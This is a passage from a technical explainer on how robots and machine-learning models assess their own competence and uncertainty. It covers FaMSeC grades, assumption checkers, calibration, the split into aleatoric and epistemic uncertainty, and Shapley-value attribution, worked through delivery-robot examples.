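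q = ±√(|Δμ| / R) × H

score = 2 / (1 + exp(−5q))

The published formula divides q by 5 rather than multiplying q by 5. Only multiplication makes the score level off near q = ±1, as the paper describes. Multiplication also fits the reported scores, some of which are below 0.4.

Suppose the trusted solver earns 500 points on average and the everyday solver 300, both with a standard deviation of 200, and rewards span 2,000 points. Then H is about 0.34, the square root of 200/2,000 is about 0.32, and q is about −0.11. The everyday solver scores 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means it is as good as the trusted solver. If it averaged 700 points, it would score 1.26.

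The trusted solver is too slow to run before every delivery, so the designer runs it in advance on many practice tasks and trains a *surrogate model* to predict the solver's rewards from features of the task. For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues used 341 random road networks to train one neural network to predict the average reward and another to predict its spread. On a new map, the truck simulates only its own policy and compares the results with the surrogate's prediction.

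A dispatcher can use this kind of grade to tell when a planner's settings are no longer adequate for its task. In simulations that ran the trusted solver directly, a planner that looked ten steps ahead scored 1.01 on a map with 13 intersections but 0.43 on one with 45. The trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead on the larger map.

But the grade only compares the solver with a reference, so a score of 1 can mean that both solvers are excellent or that both are poor. The surrogate may be wrong about maps unlike those in its training set. The bell curve is also a rough approximation for this task. The truck usually either arrives or gets caught, so its rewards form two separate clusters, which a mean and a standard deviation describe badly.

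### Reassessing during the task

The robot can compute both grades before it leaves, but conditions change on the way. Repeating the assessment at every moment would take a lot of computation, because the work grows with the number of simulated runs times the number of steps in each. A thousand runs of 50 steps take 50,000 simulated steps per assessment.

Event-triggered assessment avoids most of this work by repeating the simulation only after something unexpected happens. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* bases the trigger on the *surprise index*, which is the total probability, under the robot's own model, of all results no likelier than the one that occurred. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that crossing a bridge takes one minute, 8% that it takes two and 2% that it takes three. If the crossing takes three minutes, the index is 0.02. With a trigger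 set at 0.05, the robot would then simulate the rest of the trip again from its current position. A two-minute crossing would not trigger a new assessment, because its index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

The surprise index is a simple measure of model quality, so this method uses one factor to decide when another is out of date. A new simulation is useful if the delay has changed the robot's situation, for example by leaving it less time. It is less useful if the model is wrong about bridges in general, because the new score will contain the same error as the old one unless the robot corrects the model first.

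### Checking the designer's assumptions

FaMSeC assumes that the robot's perception works. None of its five factors concerns the camera, so a dirty lens could affect the grades only indirectly, for instance through a poor match between the model and what the robot observes. Another method, assumption-alignment tracking, can include the lens directly. The designer lists the assumptions behind the robot's algorithms and writes a small program, called a checker, for each one (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*).

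In one test, a simulated robot has to find its charger in a maze, guided by an overhead camera. Its mapping software assumes that the image has little noise, that only the robot is blue, and that only the charger is red. The path planner assumes that the obstacles don't move. The controller assumes that the robot drives straight when it moves forward. Throughout the run, the checkers test whether such assumptions hold.

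A designer will overlook some assumptions and find others hard to test. For example, the maze robot's software relied on the position of its camera, but no checker tested that position. The method therefore adds *progress checkers*, which track measures such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. These can reveal trouble whatever the cause.

The checkers' results form a more concrete factor breakdown than FaMSeC's. An operator can work out what to repair from "the robot is drifting to one side", but not from "model quality low". The breakdown is also much longer. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot may depend on a huge number of assumptions, that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself, and that nobody can know in advance which ones will matter.

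The method also turns the checks into a single score. It compares the current results with those from earlier runs and picks out the most similar moments. For each of these moments it knows how much longer the rest of the run took than the planner had expected. Suppose the robot has a deadline of 150 seconds, has used 60, and expects to need 50 more. Three similar moments from the past might lead to these predictions:

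| Actual time ÷ expected time | Predicted total | Weight (more similar = higher) | Meets the deadline? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 60 + 60 = 120 s | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 60 + 75 = 135 s | 0.3 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 60 + 100 = 160 s | 0.2 | No |

The estimated chance of success is 0.8, the total weight of the predictions that meet the deadline. The result depends on how the designer measures similarity. In the maze study, Cao and colleagues used their judgement to set the weights at 1 for each assumption checker and at 2 and 3 for the two progress checkers.

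They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes and found that runs with more violations per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They had caused the violations themselves by disturbing the camera and the wheels, so the correlations are good evidence that the checkers detect faults their designers anticipated, but weaker evidence that they detect other faults.

### Predicting when the prediction is right

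The resulting probability can be badly calibrated. A follow-up paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), tested it on the maze robot and on a real robot arm that arranges nine blocks on a table. To measure calibration, they grouped the predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between predicted and actual frequencies. For the arm, the average gap was 24.4 percentage points.

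They then trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's forecast of success or failure was correct. It uses four features:

- how different the current situation is from the most similar ones in the training data
- how confident the first model is
- how much of the predicted total time has passed
- how much of the task the robot has completed

The table also includes a version of the first model trained on the second model's data. "Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

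| Model | Maze: calibration error | Maze: ranking | Arm: calibration error | Arm: ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 9.2% | 0.916 | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| First model, more data | 3.9% | 0.985 | 17.1% | 0.886 |
| Second model | 0.7% | 0.939 | 2.6% | 0.948 |

The improvement in calibration is large, but a standard correction of the first model's probabilities achieved the same 0.7% in the maze. The ranking figures are hard to compare because the first model separates successes from failures, while the second separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones. The rise from 0.774 to 0.948 for the arm therefore does not mean the robot became that much better at predicting success. The arm's thousands of test cases are moments from a few dozen runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate runs would.

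No single feature was enough by itself. In the maze, models with only one of the four had ranking scores between 0.57 and 0.69.

An operator must combine the two models to get the chance of success. If the first model forecasts failure and the second gives that forecast a 90% chance of being correct, the robot has a 10% chance of success. This figure is calibrated only if the second model is calibrated separately for forecasts of success and forecasts of failure. Otherwise, its errors could cancel out across the two groups, and the overall calibration error would not show them.

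### Listing the factors or fusing them

Cao and colleagues point out that FaMSeC has no systematic way to combine its factors into an overall assessment. Israelsen and colleagues agree that the combined score is still largely notional. When they showed human operators outcome assessment and solver quality, they listed the two grades without combining them. One of their suggestions for combining the grades is to report only the worst.

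The first problem with adding the grades is that they use different scales. On the outcome scale, 0 means that gains and shortfalls balance, and 1 is the best possible score. On the solver scale, 0 is the worst possible score, and 1 means that the planner matches the trusted one. Israelsen and Ahmed allow the scales to differ as long as it is clear which direction means more confidence. That is enough to read the grades separately but not to add them. For example, a robot with an outcome score of 0 and a solver score of 1 has the same total as a robot with an outcome score of −0.5 and a solver score of 1.5. The first robot's gains and shortfalls balance with a planner that matches the trusted one, while the second robot is likely to fall short even though its planner is better than the trusted one.

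Moving both grades to the same range does not solve the problem. If the designer subtracts 1 from the solver score, that score also runs from −1 to 1, but a planner as good as the trusted one now scores 0. Under the worst-grade rule, a robot with such a planner could never get a positive overall score, however safe the task. The designer would have to decide how much confidence to place in a planner that matches the trusted one, because the formulas do not specify this.

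Even if the grades shared a perfect common scale, their dependence on one another would cause problems. Israelsen and colleagues give an example in which the truck had to stop planning before its solver had found a good policy. Every simulated run then ended below zero, so the outcome score was −1, although the map offered several escape routes and a finished policy did much better. A dispatcher who saw only the outcome score might conclude that the delivery was too dangerous, when the truck needed more time to plan. Adding the solver grade to the outcome score would count the unfinished planning twice.

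An error in the model can have the opposite effect. Suppose a bridge on the route has closed and the robot's map doesn't show the closure. The simulated trips all use the bridge, so the outcome score might be 0.9. Even if the robot could compute a model grade and it came out at −0.9, the average of the two would be 0, the same as for a task with balanced gains and losses. That average would hide the model error, which makes the 0.9 meaningless.

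Later grades mostly depend on earlier ones, not the reverse. For example, a bad policy makes the outcome score misleading, but a bad outcome score is no reason to doubt the solver grade. An operator could therefore read the grades in order, from the user's intent to the model, the solver and the outcome, and stop at the first poor one. A fused display could likewise show the outcome score only when the earlier grades are good enough, and otherwise report that the robot can't assess the task. This is hard to do for now because there is no complete method for producing the grades at the start of the list.

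Designers could also learn from experience how to combine the grades, as assumption-alignment tracking does. They would record the grades over many runs and estimate how often the robot succeeded with each combination. The scales would no longer need to match, and the result would be a probability of success that an operator can compare with her threshold. But they would need enough failed runs to learn from, and the estimate would be least reliable for combinations the robot had never encountered.

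## Can uncertainty be split into noise and lack of knowledge?

Unlike FaMSeC's grades, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty share a scale, and the usual formulas make them add up exactly to the total.

Noise and lack of knowledge seem to call for different responses. If a delivery is risky because traffic varies from day to day, recording more trips won't make the next one more predictable, so the operator has to accept the risk or cancel. If the robot has never driven in snow, she can collect data in snow first or steer it herself. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with an image classifier. A human may recognise an object that is visible but unfamiliar to the model, but if something hides the object, it is better to take a new picture.

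Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who is forced to decide. This fits the go-or-cancel example, where a score that reflected all the robot's information was enough. Separating noise from lack of knowledge can help an operator who can also gather data or take over.

### How an ensemble supplies the two parts

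When a single network outputs 50%, its output doesn't show whether the outcome is random or the network lacks the knowledge to predict it. The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of copies of one model trained from different random starting weights, with the training data in different random orders. Ideally, the copies' predictions differ where the data leave the answer unsettled and agree elsewhere. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses ten copies.

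To predict a number, such as a delivery time, each model gives a mean and a variance, which combine as follows:

total variance = mean of the variances + variance of the means

Suppose one model predicts 27 minutes and another 33, each with a variance of 16 square minutes. The mean of the variances is 16, which is the aleatoric part. The two means lie 3 minutes either side of 30, so their variance is 9, which is the epistemic part, and the total variance is 25.

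For outcomes such as success or failure, most researchers use *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. A trip with a 90% chance of success has about 0.47. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

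The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if someone knew which model was right, so it serves as the aleatoric part. *Mutual information* is the uncertainty that this knowledge would remove, so it serves as the epistemic part. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) used such a split to choose informative training data and to let an expert weigh the risk of model error separately from the risk of random outcomes.

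### The same total with different advice

In each row of this table, two models estimate the chance that a delivery succeeds.

| Estimates of the two models | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The average is 50% in every row, so a single score would be the same for all of them. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for a success and −20 for a failure, the operator would cancel and get 0. But suppose one of the models in the second row is right, each is equally likely to be, and she could find out which. She would send the robot when the chance is 90%, which is worth 7, and cancel when it is 10%. Knowing which model is right is therefore worth 3.5 per trip on average in the second row and nothing in the first, so a test run that uses few resources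 could be worthwhile in the second.

The exact shares depend on the measure. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance formula splits the second row's total of 0.25 into 0.09 for noise and 0.16 for lack of knowledge. The epistemic share is then 64%, compared with 53% for entropy.

### When models agree because none of them knows

The advice for the first row assumes that models agree because they have learned that the outcome is random, but they may also agree because they all lack the same information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to the robot. The robot has made all its trips in one district and must now deliver in another, through a gate that is either always open or always locked. A million more trips in the home district would leave its estimated chance of finding the gate open at 50%, but one visit to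 the gate would show whether it is open.

By the mutual-information measure, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic, because someone who knows the state of the gate has no uncertainty left. But epistemic uncertainty is also commonly defined as the part that more training data removes, and more of the robot's usual data removes none of this bit. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. One could reply that "more data" should include a visit to the gate, but Young answers that systems built on the definition usually collect more of the same data. Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. An operator could use this distinction to decide whether to let the robot gain experience or to send someone to look at the gate.

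An ensemble may miss epistemic uncertainty. If training leads every model to the best available estimate, 50%, the models agree perfectly and the formula counts the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. Young proves that disagreement can vanish in this way while the true epistemic part stays positive. When models instead fit a fixed data set exactly, their disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights, which the designer chooses.

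*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. If a model represents complete ignorance by treating every chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the formula classes only 0.28 bits of its uncertainty as epistemic and 0.72 as aleatoric. The epistemic part reaches 1 bit only if the model rules out every chance except 0 and 100% and treats those two as equally likely, even though ruling out the chances in between requires more knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues accept the arithmetic but object to using the result as a measure of ignorance.

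They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before a model has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the outcome is a coin flip.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance formula instead, on the grounds that it avoids the known defects of mutual information. It does fix one of them, because the variance of the probabilities is the same for equally wide beliefs. Mutual information is 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly from 30% to 70% but 0.08 bits for one spread from 45% to 85%. However, the variance formula still classifies two thirds of the uncertainty as aleatoric (1/6 out of 1/4) for the model that knows nothing.

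Small ensembles also distort the split, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose nine of ten models give a 100% chance of success and the tenth gives 90%. Only the tenth model's prediction is uncertain, yet the aleatoric part (0.047 bits) is larger than the epistemic part (0.034 bits). Christensen and colleagues prove that, for two possible outcomes, this is the smallest aleatoric part that ten predictions with the same total uncertainty can have. With N models, whenever the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, it limits the values that the epistemic part can take.

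Large networks tend to be very confident, so many of their predictions fall in this range. When Christensen and colleagues increased the size of their image classifiers from 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share fell to about 20%. Adding models to the ensemble raised the share. A display that shows "20% epistemic" therefore reflects the size and number of the networks as well as the task.

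### The boundary depends on what the system measures

Uncertainty caused by a dirty lens is hard to classify as noise or lack of knowledge. Additional blurred training images would not reveal what is behind the blur, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that has only the blurred image. But the operator can reduce it by wiping the lens. More generally, *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring more features can reduce uncertainty that researchers call irreducible.

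New features can also shift uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic. In an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), two classes overlap when a model uses one feature but separate when it uses two, so aleatoric uncertainty falls. Epistemic uncertainty rises because the same training examples now leave more empty space between them.

Some researchers conclude that the distinction only makes sense relative to a model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random in an ordinary model but largely predictable in one that includes the coin's full physical state. This answers the objection mathematically, because a designer can fix the model and its features, but the operator is not restricted to them. De Jong and colleagues warn that people often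 have information the model lacks, and may do better than the model even when all its uncertainty is classed as noise. A label such as "more training won't help, but another photo might" would be safer than "irreducible".

### Do current methods separate the two parts?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested eighteen methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For each of the twelve methods that allow the entropy split, they ranked the images by estimated aleatoric uncertainty and again by estimated epistemic uncertainty. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they put the unavoidable amount at 0.45 or less. They concluded that the formulas fail to separate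 the two kinds of uncertainty.

De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test, since accurate estimates must be correlated if the true quantities are. They changed one kind of uncertainty at a time instead. Training on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and swapping labels at random should raise only the aleatoric one. They then correlated each estimate with the resulting rise in errors. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the correlations had these sizes:

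| Estimate | When only the amount of data changed | When only the label noise changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | 0.97 (ideal: 1) | 0.02 (ideal: 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.95 (ideal: 0) | 1.00 (ideal: 1) |

The epistemic estimate behaved almost perfectly, but the aleatoric estimate responded to both changes. The direction of this error varies between studies. As the training set grew, aleatoric estimates fell in three of the four cases Wimmer and colleagues tested, but usually rose in smaller experiments by de Jong and colleagues, who trained for longer on small samples.

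The good epistemic result also depends on how the models were trained. When de Jong and colleagues built an ensemble by fine-tuning three copies of one pretrained network on the smaller CIFAR-10 image collection, each estimate correlated strongly (above 0.9) with the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. The tests measured averages over whole data sets, so they do not show that the split is right for a single image, which is what an operator would see.

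In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used images that many people had labelled, about fifty per image in one collection. They treated disagreement among the labellers as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and a model's error beyond that of the best possible prediction as the true epistemic uncertainty. In that collection, the two true values had a correlation of 0.87, so a high correlation between estimates of them is not necessarily a fault.

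They also compared a breakdown with a single score, but tested them with a computer rule rather than with people. The rule selected images that a model should decline to classify, to limit both the model's total error and its avoidable error. On the two data sets where these errors ranked the images in clearly different orders, the best weighted combination of the two estimates was only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than the best single estimate, for the median of fourteen methods, and both remained far from the ideal.

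Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of thirteen real data sets and generated artificial numerical outcomes with known noise, so that they could compare uncertainty estimates with the true values. Across seventeen methods, the correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty (noise). When epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible answers, most methods' two estimates were only slightly more correlated with each other than the true quantities were, and those of ordinary ensembles were slightly less correlated. However, most methods missed the bias of their own predictions. If a model is too simple for the task, all its copies can make the same mistake, and their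 agreement then wrongly suggests low epistemic uncertainty.

### What makes the split more reliable

Noise and lack of knowledge can be estimated by different methods. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's entropy with a measure of how far an image lies from the training data, and the correlation between the two measures fell to 0.15. The distance measure detected corrupted images best, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared on stronger ones.

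A designer can also train the aleatoric part on direct evidence of ambiguity. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimate was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for both. The aleatoric estimate correlated with disagreement between human annotators, but only on data sets that included labels for that disagreement.

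Repeated outcomes for the same input provide evidence about the split that single outcomes cannot. Suppose the robot makes each of many trips twice under identical conditions. If every trip has a 50% chance of success, the two results differ half the time. If half the trips have a 90% chance and the rest 10%, the results differ only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A score of 50% for every trip is calibrated in both cases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends calibration to several outcomes for the same input, and proves limits on the error of the split when a model passes this stricter test. Trips can be repeated exactly in a simulator, but not on a real street.

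Even if uncertainty were split perfectly into bits of noise and bits of missing knowledge, the operator could not tell from the split whether gathering data is worthwhile. In both rows below, one of the two models is right, and the two are equally likely.

| Estimates of the two models | Epistemic part | Value of finding out which is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 100% | 0.17 bits | 0 |
| 60% and 74% | 0.02 bits | 1 per trip |

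In the first row, both estimates are above the operator's threshold of 67%, so she sends the robot regardless of which model is right. In the second row, the threshold lies between the estimates, so her decision depends on which model is right, even though the epistemic part is about ten times smaller.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore start from the decision. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the best decision she can make with her current beliefs. The reducible part is how much new data would lower that loss, which depends on which data she collects and how the model learns from them. In their view, mutual information only estimates the long-run reduction in uncertainty, sometimes badly, though it is still useful for choosing the next training example. They recommend estimating the benefit of a realistic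 amount of new data rather than an unlimited amount. For the delivery robot, this could be the expected gain from one test run, measured in the same units as the operator's payoffs.

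## Can uncertainty be divided among a model's inputs?

An operator who learns that most of a robot's uncertainty comes from noise still doesn't know whether to wipe the lens or choose a flatter street. To decide that, she needs to know which of the robot's inputs the uncertainty comes from. Most methods that try to tell her produce an additive attribution:

reported quantity = baseline + part 1 + part 2 + … + part d

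Here d is the number of inputs. More than one division satisfies the equation. In the earlier example, the drop of 20 points was divided into 12 for the slope and 8 for the blurred image, but 20 and 0 would also add up to 20. The Shapley value is a rule for choosing one of these divisions.

### The Shapley rule

The rule treats the inputs as players in a game. A *coalition* S is any group of inputs, and its value v(S) is the reported quantity when the robot knows only the inputs in S. The share of input j is

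φⱼ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every coalition S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The square bracket is the change in value when j joins the coalition. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two inputs, there are two orders, and each counts for half.

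Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, list four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

- The shares sum to the value with all inputs known minus the value with none known.
- Two inputs that change the value of every coalition equally get equal shares.
- An input that never changes the value gets zero.
- If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

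These conditions make the division fair for a given v, but they don't say what v should measure. The designer has to choose that.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining its uncertainty

Usually, v(S) is the model's average prediction given the inputs in S. To explain uncertainty, a designer keeps the formula and replaces v with a measure of uncertainty.

The two explanations can be completely different. Watson and colleagues give an example with two inputs, where one sets the average outcome and the other sets its spread. For the delivery robot, distance might set the expected delivery time, and the hour of the day might set how much traffic varies around it. An explanation of the predicted time attributes the whole difference to distance and none to the hour, although the operator can use the hour to judge how much spare time to allow.

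Real data can show the same contrast. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasts of bicycle rentals. Whether a day was a working day had a strong effect on the predicted rentals but not on the uncertainty about the day as a whole. The reverse was true of the temperature and humidity at six in the morning. But the explanations of a prediction and of its uncertainty can also agree. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) examines a neural network that corrects gyroscope readings with the help of a star tracker. One gyroscope axis received the largest share of both the predicted correction and its uncertainty.

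### A worked example with entropy

Watson and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. In the simplest version of their game, the value of a coalition of inputs is the entropy that remains once the robot knows those inputs. Suppose the robot has a camera and a slope sensor, and the outcome is whether the delivery succeeds.

| Readings the robot has | Uncertainty left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 bit |
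| Camera | 0.6 bits |
| Slope sensor | 0.8 bits |
| Both | 0.1 bits |

The change that each sensor makes depends on which reading comes first, so the Shapley value averages over the two orders.

| Order | Change from the camera | Change from the slope sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera, then slope sensor | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 |
| Slope sensor, then camera | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
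| Average | −0.55 | −0.35 |

The shares sum to −0.9, which is the drop from 1 bit to 0.1.

A negative share means the reading lowered the robot's uncertainty, so −0.55 does not indicate a camera fault. If mud covered the lens, the image would contain almost no useful information, and the camera's share would be close to zero. An operator who looks for the largest number on this display would find the most useful sensor rather than the faulty one.

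She also can't use the shares to predict what would happen if a sensor failed. Alone, the camera removes 0.4 bits and the slope sensor 0.2, but together they remove 0.9. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.3 bits equally, which credits the camera with 0.55. If the camera failed, though, uncertainty would rise by 0.7 bits, from 0.1 to 0.8. The gap between a sensor's share and the effect of losing it is larger when sensors are redundant. Two identical cameras that each cut the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.1 would get −0.45 apiece, although losing either one would leave the uncertainty unchanged.

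Entropy also doesn't distinguish likely success from likely failure. It is 0.1 bits whether the chance of success is 98.7% or 1.3%. A reading that raises the chance of success from 30% to 70% leaves the entropy at 0.88 bits, so if it is the robot's only reading, its share is zero. Yet that reading moves the chance of success from well below the operator's threshold of 67% to just above it.

Watson and colleagues discuss another game, whose value measures how far a coalition's forecast is from the final forecast. It gives this reading a share of 0.49 bits, but that share doesn't indicate whether the reading made success more or less likely. For a delivery that either succeeds or fails, a designer could more simply divide the probability of success. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its probability, so dividing the entropy separately adds little. It adds more when the robot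 predicts a quantity such as delivery time, whose spread can change while its average stays the same.

### Compared with what?

Some shares are positive even in this first version of the game. Watson and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be made concrete with a delivery robot. Suppose its deliveries succeed 75% of the time on dry days and 50% on wet ones, and four days in five are dry. Before the robot checks the weather, the chance of success is 70% and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If its rain sensor correctly detects a wet day, the robot becomes more uncertain about the delivery. The entropy rises to 1 bit, and the weather reading gets a share of +0.12.

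The baseline in this version is a robot with no information about the trip, which is an odd comparison for an operator used to a robot with working sensors. Watson and colleagues used a different value function in their experiments. It averages the uncertainty the robot would have if it had all its inputs, using the values that the unknown inputs usually take. The shares then sum to today's uncertainty minus the average uncertainty over all trips.

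Suppose the lens is dirty on half of all trips and the street is steep on half, independently of each other.

| | Gentle street | Steep street |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean lens | 0.2 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Dirty lens | 0.6 bits | 0.8 bits |

The average trip has an uncertainty of 0.5 bits. Today the lens is dirty and the street is gentle, and the uncertainty is 0.6 bits. Learning that the lens is dirty raises the average from 0.5 to 0.7, and then learning that the street is gentle lowers it to 0.6. The changes are the same in the other order, so the lens contributes +0.2 bits and the street −0.1.

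These shares are much closer to what the operator wants to know. A positive share now means that an input makes this trip more uncertain than usual. But "usual" depends on the trips that the designer used for the comparison. If the lens was dirty on all of them, the baseline already includes the dirt and the lens gets a share of zero. An operator who saw only this breakdown would have no reason to clean the lens.

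### Tests with planted causes

Watson and colleagues tested whether the shares identify a source of uncertainty they had added themselves. They trained boosted decision trees on four data sets, two of them medical, and added a small amount of random noise to one feature of the test cases. The altered features then received large shares, some positive and some negative. They showed this in plots and did not report a success rate. Negative shares would also be awkward on a display, because a corrupted reading can happen to fall where the model is confident, and the operator would then see the corrupted sensor listed as a source of certainty.

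Another experiment used artificial data with ten features, five of which determined only the average outcome and the other five only its spread. Watson and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 cases, then calculated a range for each feature that should contain its share of the uncertainty in 90% of new cases. They fit the model on half of the data, computed the shares on the other half, and cut off the highest and lowest 5%. The 90% rate is proven to hold as long as the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

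| Features | Range of shares in the model of the spread |
| --- | --- |
| Narrowest range among the five that set the spread | −0.23 to 0.30 |
| Widest range among the five that set the spread | −0.48 to 1.03 |
| All five that set only the average | within −0.06 to 0.13 |

Across 50 repetitions, the ranges contained between 89.7% and 90.4% of new shares. A designer could use the ranges to leave out inputs that hardly ever affect the uncertainty. The guarantee covers where the computed shares will fall, not whether they are correct, so a model that has learned the wrong source of uncertainty can produce shares that stay within their range but are always wrong.

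In a harder version, Watson and colleagues trained on 5,000 cases and deleted some entries at random. With half of the data missing, there was still a 68% chance that a feature that affected the spread ranked above one that did not, compared with 50% for guessing.

The method can also divide noise and lack of knowledge separately among the inputs. Because of the condition on weighted sums, each input's two shares add up to its share of the total uncertainty, so a display could report that the lens contributes mostly noise and the snow mostly lack of knowledge. If the estimate of noise (aleatoric uncertainty) also responds to a shortage of data, as it did in the tests by de Jong and colleagues, these shares will be wrong too.

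### Forecasts with several parts

A robot on a long trip has to predict several quantities at once, such as the time each leg will take. Koenen and colleagues extend the entropy game to such forecasts in three versions, which differ in how they treat the connections between those quantities.

| Game | Uncertainty it divides |
| --- | --- |
| Marginal | Each leg by itself |
| Sequential | Each leg, given the times of the earlier legs |
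| Joint | All legs together |

An input's sequential shares sum to its joint share, so an operator can see on which leg a problem arises. The sum of its marginal shares minus its joint share measures how the input changes the dependence between legs, which the marginal games cannot detect. Koenen and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial forecast of four quantities, in which one of the four inputs affected only the correlations between the quantities. That input received exactly zero in every marginal game but had the largest negative shares in the sequential game.

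Dependence matters to an operator because delays on different legs may occur together. Suppose the time for each of two legs has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The standard deviation of the total time is 7.1 minutes if the legs are independent, and 9.8 minutes if their correlation is 0.92, about the same as in the artificial forecast. But the joint entropy is 1.35 bits lower in the correlated case, because knowing the time for the first leg greatly reduces uncertainty about the second. An input such as heavy rain that makes the two times correlated could therefore get a negative share of the joint entropy while making a very late arrival more likely. If the operator cares about the total time, the designer should divide the uncertainty of that total, not the joint entropy.

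The games also showed a difference between two forecasters of electricity use, DeepAR and Chronos, whose average errors were almost the same (0.127 and 0.130). Over 100 forecasts, effects on dependence made up a much larger part of the shares for Chronos, a general-purpose model not trained on this data set, than for DeepAR. The size of the difference is uncertain because two ways of estimating Chronos's entropy gave substantially different results.

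### Dividing variance

Many systems report a variance instead of an entropy. If a network outputs both a predicted value and a variance for the noise around it, a designer can apply any standard explanation method to the variance. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* that this simple approach did better than more complex ones in most settings.

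When uncertainty is measured as the variance between an ensemble's models, dividing it among the inputs takes another step. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) explain each model's prediction separately and then calculate how the explanations vary.

| | Due to slope | Due to wind | Predicted delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
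| Model A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance between models | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The models disagree about the slope and about the wind, but in opposite directions, so the disagreements partly cancel in the total. The covariance between the two columns is −2, and it counts twice, once for each ordering of the pair, so the variance of the total is 4 + 1 − 2 × 2 = 1.

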